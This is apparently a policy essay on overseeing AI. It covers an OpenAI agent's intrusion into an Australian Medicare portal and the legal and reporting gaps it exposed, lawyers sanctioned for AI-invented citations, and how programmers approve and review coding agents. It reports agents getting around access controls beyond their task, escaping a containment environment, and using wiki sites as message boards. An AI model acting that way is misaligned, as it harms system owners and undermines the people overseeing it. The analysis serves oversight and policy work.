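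OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. "We also should have handled our response better," the company wrote in its apology of 29 September. It offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, and set up an Australian taskforce. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, has said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September. The wish to finish investigating explains some of the 29 days, but not that omission or the choice of a public inbox.

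The government spent some of its 14 days checking that the flaw was real. But OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, and Services Australia did not contact the company for details until twelve days later, on 22 September. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, an official inquiry led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new this one was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy, a delay that faster reporting by OpenAI would not have prevented.

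### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agent reached patient records. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own review found none. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Marles described the files as aggregated medical statistics and the impact as "relatively minor". In November Albanese also called the direct implications minor, but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. Both judgements fit the known facts, but outsiders could not check them because neither side had released the agent's activity logs by early October.

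Accounts of what the agent wrote to the server differ. Albanese said at his press conference that it had written files to an internal server, and that investigators were still looking into this. In its email, OpenAI described "a small test file" that the model had created and read back. The Record, a cybersecurity news site whose findings Bot Mutiny reports, suggested that the files may instead have been chart images, which the portal had produced automatically for every chart request since at least 2018. After The Record published its analysis, OpenAI stated publicly that its model had run commands and written files. The agent therefore probably did write something, but it is unclear what.

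OpenAI's account also changed on whether credentials, such as passwords or keys, were accessed. In September it told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of this. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's later public post listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. If so, a rule that requires early reports must allow for corrections, and officials should not treat a first report as complete.

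The agent may not have hacked the portal at all. The Record found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened the portal to guests without accounts, so some of the agent's requests may have been ones that guests were allowed to make. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in an interview with The Record that he could not yet tell whether the episode would count as a hack.

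### An act that no person intended

The basic hacking offence in Australian federal law is section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. A prosecutor has to prove that a person intentionally caused access to restricted data, or intentionally changed it, knowing that the access or change was unauthorised. Data counts as restricted only if an access control protects it.

The prosecutor might be able to prove the first of these. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and an OpenAI researcher's decision to start the agent may meet that test. A court would still have to decide which of the files were restricted, which depends on the open question about guest access. Intention and knowledge would be much harder to prove. The researcher wanted a spending figure, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew the agent was in the portal. The agent is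 not a person in law, so a court could not convict it, however deliberate its behaviour looked.

Prosecuting the company instead of the researcher doesn't help much either. The Code attributes the acts of employees, officers and agents to their company, but "agent" there has its older legal meaning of a person with authority to act for someone else. A court can also find a company at fault because its culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. A prosecutor could try to argue this from OpenAI's use of an experimental model with few safeguards and no effective real-time monitoring. But that looks more like carelessness than permission to break in, and carelessness is not enough for this offence.

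OpenAI's position would be weaker if the same thing happened now. After the Hugging Face incident and 19 published cases, the company knows that its agents sometimes get into systems they should not access. Someone who starts a similar agent without precautions may be reckless, meaning they are aware of a substantial risk and take it without justification. But section 478.1 requires intention and knowledge, and awareness of a risk does not establish either.

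Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer interviewed in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), says that no current offence governs harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence". For access to computer data, a negligent developer would not be criminally liable either. A civil negligence claim would not require intent, but Services Australia would have to show a loss, and Australian courts are cautious about compensating purely financial losses such as the cost of an investigation.

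Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. By November the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

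### Who had a duty to report

Several Australian laws already require organisations to report cyber incidents, but they place the duty on the victim. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires many businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours.

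None of these laws fits OpenAI's position, because the company neither held the data nor ran the portal, and its agent is not known to have reached any personal information. The drafters had no reason to require intruders to report break-ins, because criminals would not do so. Unlike a typical intruder, an AI developer has a legal department, keeps records of what its agent did and can be made to hand them over. The review's third recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", suggests that no suitable duty already existed.

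California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, does require the developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law, as enacted, covers four kinds of incident.

| Incident under SB 53 | The Medicare portal |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury | No: the weights were not involved |
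| A catastrophic risk comes about, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | No: the effects were minor |
| The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury | No: OpenAI may have lost control for a time, but nobody was hurt |
| Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not: the agent got around the portal's controls, and nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI |

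SB 53 would therefore almost certainly not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer to the fourth kind, because the models left an environment OpenAI had built to contain them. But a lawyer could argue that the models had deceived nobody and that OpenAI was testing their hacking skill at the time.

If SB 53 had applied, it would have helped Australia only indirectly. OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 27 August, fifteen days after 12 August and two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, and SB 53 does not require that office to warn a foreign government. The EU AI Act also has a reporting duty for serious incidents.

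SB 53's threshold is high because its drafters were concerned with catastrophes, and an office that received a report every time an agent tried to get past an access restriction would soon stop reading them. But incidents with small effects can reveal a dangerous tendency while it is still easy to correct. An agent as persistent with a hospital's booking system as this one was with a portal that held statistics could do real harm, and a regulator would want to hear about the portal incident first.

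### Australia's proposals

PM&C ran its inquiry with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and other agencies. On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced a new AI safety regulator. The full review came later. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

Under the plan, developers of the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, quickly tell the government about incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties".

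The reference to development is important because OpenAI had not released the model that entered the portal, in Australia or anywhere else, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it. Enforcement may still be difficult, because the companies that build such models are mostly foreign. Australia can put pressure on them through their Australian business. PM&C's second recommendation is to keep encouraging these firms to set up research and safety work in the country, with the stated aim of gaining leverage over them.

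The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official, the company is guilty even if its directors didn't know about the bribe, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. "Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm", in *Dynamic Business*, describes the AI offence as a world first.

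An offence of this kind would remove the problem of intent, but a court would still have to decide what steps were reasonable. Firms have had years to learn what an anti-bribery programme involves, but there is no agreed standard for supervising an experimental agent. Michael Duffy of Monash University expects "problems of proof, working out if harms were foreseeable and proving fault". The bribery law makes the company prove that its procedures were adequate, while the wording in the review could require prosecutors to prove that a developer's precautions fell short, using evidence held on the developer's computers.

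Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties would be more useful. He points to workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct can bring a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Santow's approach suits the Medicare case better. The harm was slight and unintended, but a penalty for 29 days of silence would have been easy to justify, and a court would not have had to decide what an agent intended. Walsh's objection is stronger for a company that keeps offending and treats the fines as a cost of doing business.

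Either approach might have missed this incident. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether it would have breached the proposed laws.

### What a regulator can see for itself

A reporting deadline usually runs from the moment the developer discovers an incident. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and the deadline would never have started for a developer that never looked through its records. To shorten that first period, a law has to require monitoring as well as reporting, and someone has to check that the monitoring works.

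After a developer finds an incident, it still has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to disclose. OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese's announcement reached Australia. It said the activity at the institute fell below its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with public use. Its agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. A regulator might well want to hear about failed attempts, but OpenAI chose the thresholds and, according to Bot Mutiny, did not state them in its post.

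A company may also recognise an incident and keep it to itself. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. The company then acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and it called for more transparency about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It emailed Services Australia four days later.

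The wiki case, which journalists and employees revealed, also shows that developers are not the only source of information. In May and June, swarms of agents probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, separately linked these agents to OpenAI, which said that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Website owners can also check their own records, though nothing public suggests that Services Australia had noticed the agent before reading the email.

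A regulator can learn only some of the facts about an incident without the developer's help. Outsiders can sometimes see that something automated probed a website, but they usually cannot tell which model did it, what task it had, or whether a person told it to break in. The developer has this information, which is needed to distinguish a crime from an accident. PM&C acknowledges that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models do, and it recommends secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. These would give the government people who know what to ask for, but they could also leave the regulator dependent on the goodwill of the firms it supervises. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test models and investigate incidents.

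Heavier penalties could make the dependence worse. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it chose to search its old records, and each case it published gave critics and potential plaintiffs more material. If a developer expects every discovery to lead to a prosecution, its lawyers may advise it to search less. To reduce this problem, PM&C recommends, in its fourth recommendation, that the government explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that a company gives them about a cyberattack. Such protections can shield a careless company from the consequences of what it admits. Parliament could limit that risk by protecting only prompt reports and by punishing a developer more heavily for hiding an incident than for the incident itself.

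## Lawyers and invented citations: a duty on users to check AI output

Australia's proposals would put new duties on developers, but in legal work courts have put the duty on the user. A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for everything in it, whichever tool wrote it. Legal work is unusually well suited to such a rule because lawyers are trained to check sources, judges can fine or suspend them, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a case exists. Even so, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that a public database listed 2,334 cases of AI-invented material in court documents by 23 November 2026.

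In a brief, the written argument filed with a court, a lawyer relies on earlier decisions and cites each one so that the judge can find it. A language model can write a correctly formatted citation to a decision that does not exist. It can also cite a real decision for something that is not in it. Courts call both errors hallucinations.

### What lawyers must check

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is decades older than generative AI. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas held that several lawyers in a patent dispute had broken the rule by signing briefs with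 AI-generated quotations and citations.

The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, applied existing professional duties to generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers may use the tools but must verify the output. The amount of checking needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Lawyers who manage a firm must also set clear policies on AI use. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules of conduct.

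England's High Court took a similar position in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, saying that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that the court warned of penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

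### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a Delaware brief

The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

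The lawyers in *Mata* could plead ignorance of a new tool, but the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, could not. Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and was leading its trial of an AI search tool. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo used this tool to draft and condense arguments, gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, and filed the brief without verifying the cases personally or rechecking the citations after their review.

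Rollo filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants told the court that it contained invented quotations and legal propositions. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day and attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review. But Vice Chancellor Lori Will found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) that the correction mostly removed quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for a statement about the financial interests of people who run companies. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such statement.

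On 1 July, Will ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why the court should not penalise them. Rollo had to state who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received, and whether any lawyer had read the cited decisions. The firm had to produce its AI policy and describe its training. Will called the duty of inquiry "nondelegable", meaning that a lawyer can ask others to help with the checking but remains responsible for it.

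In November the court fined Rollo $2,500 (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026). It found that exceptional circumstances excused the firm from joint responsibility, because the firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The court did not order Rollo to take an ethics course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's internal training.

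The rule made it easy to decide who was responsible, but it did not get anyone to read *Perconti* before the brief was filed, or even before the correction. Excusing the firm also weakens its incentive to make sure AI output is checked, even though it chooses the tools and sets the workload. A firm can now hope to avoid a penalty by having a policy and a training course, whether or not its lawyers follow them.

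Other courts have adjusted the penalty to each lawyer's part in the error. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. That seems fair to the local lawyer, but nobody has time to check a brief that arrives at the last minute.

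### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. A decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough. An entry may record a suspension, a fine or only a warning.

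MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported about 712 by late that year, about 90 per cent of them from 2025. The count reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. US cases made up 1,492 of the October total. Vaquill found that 885 of these involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

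The number of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November, which would come to about 200 for the full quarter at the same pace. Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, about 230 more than the database held in late 2025, so many old decisions were probably added late. Charlotin thinks the fall is real and attributes it largely to better AI models and tools.

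National lists are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by 28 October. Lee, a barrister, told the Guardian that the true number could be much higher because many lower-court decisions are never published.

### The missing denominator

To calculate how often lawyers fail to check AI output, we would need to know how many filings they prepare with AI. AI use is clearly common. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students working at firms over the summer said they had used AI at work. But the survey doesn't tell us how many filings were prepared with it.

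Researchers at Stanford tried to measure AI use from the text of court filings. They adjusted AI detectors using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing and filings from before ChatGPT as a comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) the researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Before the adjustment, one detector had flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

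The estimated rate of invented citations in AI-written complaints depends heavily on how many complaints were written with AI. A hypothetical court receives 1,000 complaints and finds invented citations in five. If 10 per cent of the complaints were written with AI, 5 per cent of those contained a known invention. If 98 per cent were, the rate drops to about 0.5 per cent. The count of five is also uncertain, since the court may have missed other cases.

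Critics have raised similar doubts about estimates for federal courts. *Pro Se Automation* examined a random sample of 1,600 complaints by people without lawyers and estimated that the share of AI-generated text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the study relied on detection software and neglected other reasons for the growth in these lawsuits, such as the economy.

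Without a failure rate, nobody can calculate how well penalties deter lawyers either. Changes in the number of cases don't show whether fines work, because other things were changing too. Cases rose for more than two years after the fine in *Mata*, while AI use was also rising, and fell in 2026, while the models were improving. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. It might have been much worse without them.

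### Why trained people skip the check

Lawyers use AI to save time, but checking its output takes up some of the time saved. Suppose a brief cites 30 decisions and a lawyer needs ten minutes per decision to confirm that it exists and supports the argument. The full check takes five hours. If the tool invents a decision in one brief in 50, the lawyer will spend 250 hours checking for every faulty brief found.

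Suppose that opponents and judges notice half of the invented citations and that the penalty is $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count of US lawyers' cases with a recorded sum. A lawyer who never checked would pay an average of $30 per brief, far less than five hours of work is worth. The main deterrent therefore has to be damage to the lawyer's reputation and the risk of losing the right to practise. In June 2026, for example, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Lawyers who bill by the hour may be able to charge for the checking, but those on a fixed fee bear the cost themselves.

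Software can make part of the check much faster. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers free tools that compare citations with court records. These would have caught the invented citations in *Mata*. A tool that only confirms that a case exists would have missed the error in *Perconti*, because the cited decision was real and someone had to read it to see that it did not support the brief.

Better models can also make people less careful. Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, that specialist legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. A lawyer who checks at that rate finds an error in every three to six answers and has good reason to keep checking. If only one answer in a thousand contained an error, the same lawyer could check for months without finding one.

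Experiments outside law suggest that training does not solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical sources, but was free to ignore the recommendations. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the other, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

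This trial was small, and it compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without AI advice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that did make that comparison, with 758 management consultants. The researchers designed one of the tasks, a business problem, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it.

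Unlike lawyers, neither group risked a fine or the loss of a licence, and a medical or business judgement is harder to verify than a citation. Lawyers should therefore do better than these participants. But Rollo, who was trained and licensed, still left the false statements in when he filed the correction, even though the defendants had warned him.

### The case for keeping the duty on users

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, considered a special rule for generative AI and decided against it. The court explained in February that its existing rules were enough to deter misconduct (Fifth Circuit, 2026). A rule about one technology would soon be out of date. A duty to file accurate documents also covers errors from a textbook or a human assistant. The lawyer's signature also gives the court one person to question, even when nobody knows which AI tool the lawyer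 used.

The duty needs no new regulator because opposing parties do most of the checking. They receive the brief, know the subject, and gain if they find a mistake. The defendants in *Leiske* needed five days to find one. The Australian government, by contrast, learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI wrote to it.

Victims can sometimes recover their costs too. *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that a California federal court awarded $25,000 for the work of answering an error-ridden motion. *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Inns of Court, describes the *Ader* case, in which the defendants and their lawyers had to pay the plaintiff's costs from a delay caused by fake quotations. But compensation is far from automatic. Rollo's $2,500 went to the court, not to the defendants who had found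 the errors.

Judges can also reward honesty. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a brief written largely by AI, and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief*, 2026).

These arguments are convincing for lawyers but weaker for people who represent themselves, who account for about 59 per cent of the US cases in Vaquill's count. Many use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer. They have no licence to lose, and they may not know how to tell whether a decision supports their argument. A court can dismiss their claim, but that punishes them for failing at a task that lawyers train for years to do.

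### Output that waits for a reader

A brief has no effect until a judge acts on it. Before then, the lawyer can read it, the opponent can challenge it and the judge can look up the cases. In *Leiske* the judge ruled on 2 February, six days after the defendants had pointed out the errors. The errors wasted time and money, but Rollo's clients still won.

An invented citation is more dangerous in a document that nobody outside the organisation sees. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at the age of 11. The written record referred three times to a case that does not exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record only on 7 October and then discovered the error, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution*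 (2026). The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not affected the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, notes that the prosecution service had cited a fictitious case before. The service's policy already required a person to check AI output, but the decision was in force for more than five months, during which no opponent could inspect the reasons for it.

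An AI agent may leave no time for checking, because its output can be a payment, a deleted file or a message that someone has already received. A person then has to approve the action in advance, as some users of coding agents do, or be able to interrupt it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act envisages for high-risk systems. Checking the finished work also reveals little about how the agent did it. The OpenAI researcher who asked about spending on skin medicines could have confirmed that the agent's figure was correct without learning that the agent had entered a government portal to look for it.

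## Coding agents: human approval when the machine works faster than its reviewers

Programmers have gone further than most professions in letting AI agents act on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that customers ran through the company's programming interface in early 2026. Programmers are also unusually well placed to supervise an agent, because they can run a program to see whether it works, compare two versions line by line, and restore an old version if the new one fails. If human approval works badly in programming, it will probably work worse in professions without these tools.

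### Two places to check

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges for delivery twice. The agent searches the shop's code, reads the relevant files, edits a few lines and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

The first check comes before the agent takes an action that could have effects outside the project, such as installing a package or altering a database. The software can pause and ask the programmer for approval. The second check comes after the agent finishes and submits its edits as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code. Another programmer can read the changes, ask for corrections, and merge them into the main version. The team later packages that version into a release for customers.

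Reviewing a pull request and approving an agent's actions catch different problems. The reviewer sees the new code for delivery charges, but not that the agent copied a customer list to a public website while testing it. A person approving actions sees one command at a time and may not know whether the finished code is correct.

Programmers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but people rarely understate how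 careful they are, so they probably did not exaggerate how often they skip close review.

### What people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission by default before it ran most commands. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People can read every request carefully and still have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all requests. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is more revealing. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, while a permission request usually shows a command. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

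Anthropic measured vigilance in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

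These testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automatic reviewer. But having little to lose doesn't explain the decline over a session as well, because that was equally true at the start. The decline also matches the over-reliance found in experiments with doctors and consultants.

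Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

People become more willing to let coding agents run without approval as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as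 a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

That is probably right, but it does not show that the new method prevents accidents. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Programmers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34 per cent cited a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also takes time, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

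*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that users can approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving, rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. Some reports fall into both groups. One of the unclear requests was to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains.

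Knowing about the danger does not seem to make programmers review agents' actions more closely. Of the programmers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Programmers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. A rule that only required training or warnings would therefore be unlikely to change much.

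### Code review at twice the output

The second check is also under pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active programmer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI.

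The total number of pull requests tripled, because the company also had more active programmers, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39 per cent of pull requests before the change and on 21 per cent after it.

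As human review declined, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. If review had been keeping bad code out, its decline should have let more in, and the company should have had to undo more changes. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or human review may never have caught many of them, and so was already a weak check before AI made it scarce. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the second would be a problem for any law that treats a human reviewer as a safeguard.

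Reverts measure only part of quality, however. A team reverts a change when someone soon notices that it has broken something. It does not revert a security flaw that nobody has found, a fault that an engineer repairs with a further change, or clumsy code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. He and colleagues warn that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of programmers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

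The total number of reverts can also grow even when the share of changes that are reverted stays steady. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per programmer were about 40 per cent higher, while pull requests of all kinds were about 80 per cent higher. The total matters because the company's customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the rate per change.

The time each person would spend on full review depends on how many people share it. Suppose a company's agents produce 400 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes about 67 hours a day. At the April 2026 rate in He and colleagues' data, roughly 140 programmers would produce that many changes, so each would have to review for about half an hour a day, which is manageable. If only five people supervised the agents, each would need more than 13 hours a day. Full human review becomes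 impossible when a company uses agents to replace programmers as well as to speed them up.

### Why companies want people out of the way

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches customers. It covers more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Autocomplete tools increased the number of commits, or recorded changes, by about 40 per cent. The increase rose to 140 per cent when programmers added agents that work alongside them, and to 180 per cent when they also added agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

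Most of the loss came late in the process. Pull requests rose by about 150 per cent, so agents could readily produce finished proposals. The later stages, such as reviewing them and preparing a release, depended more on people.

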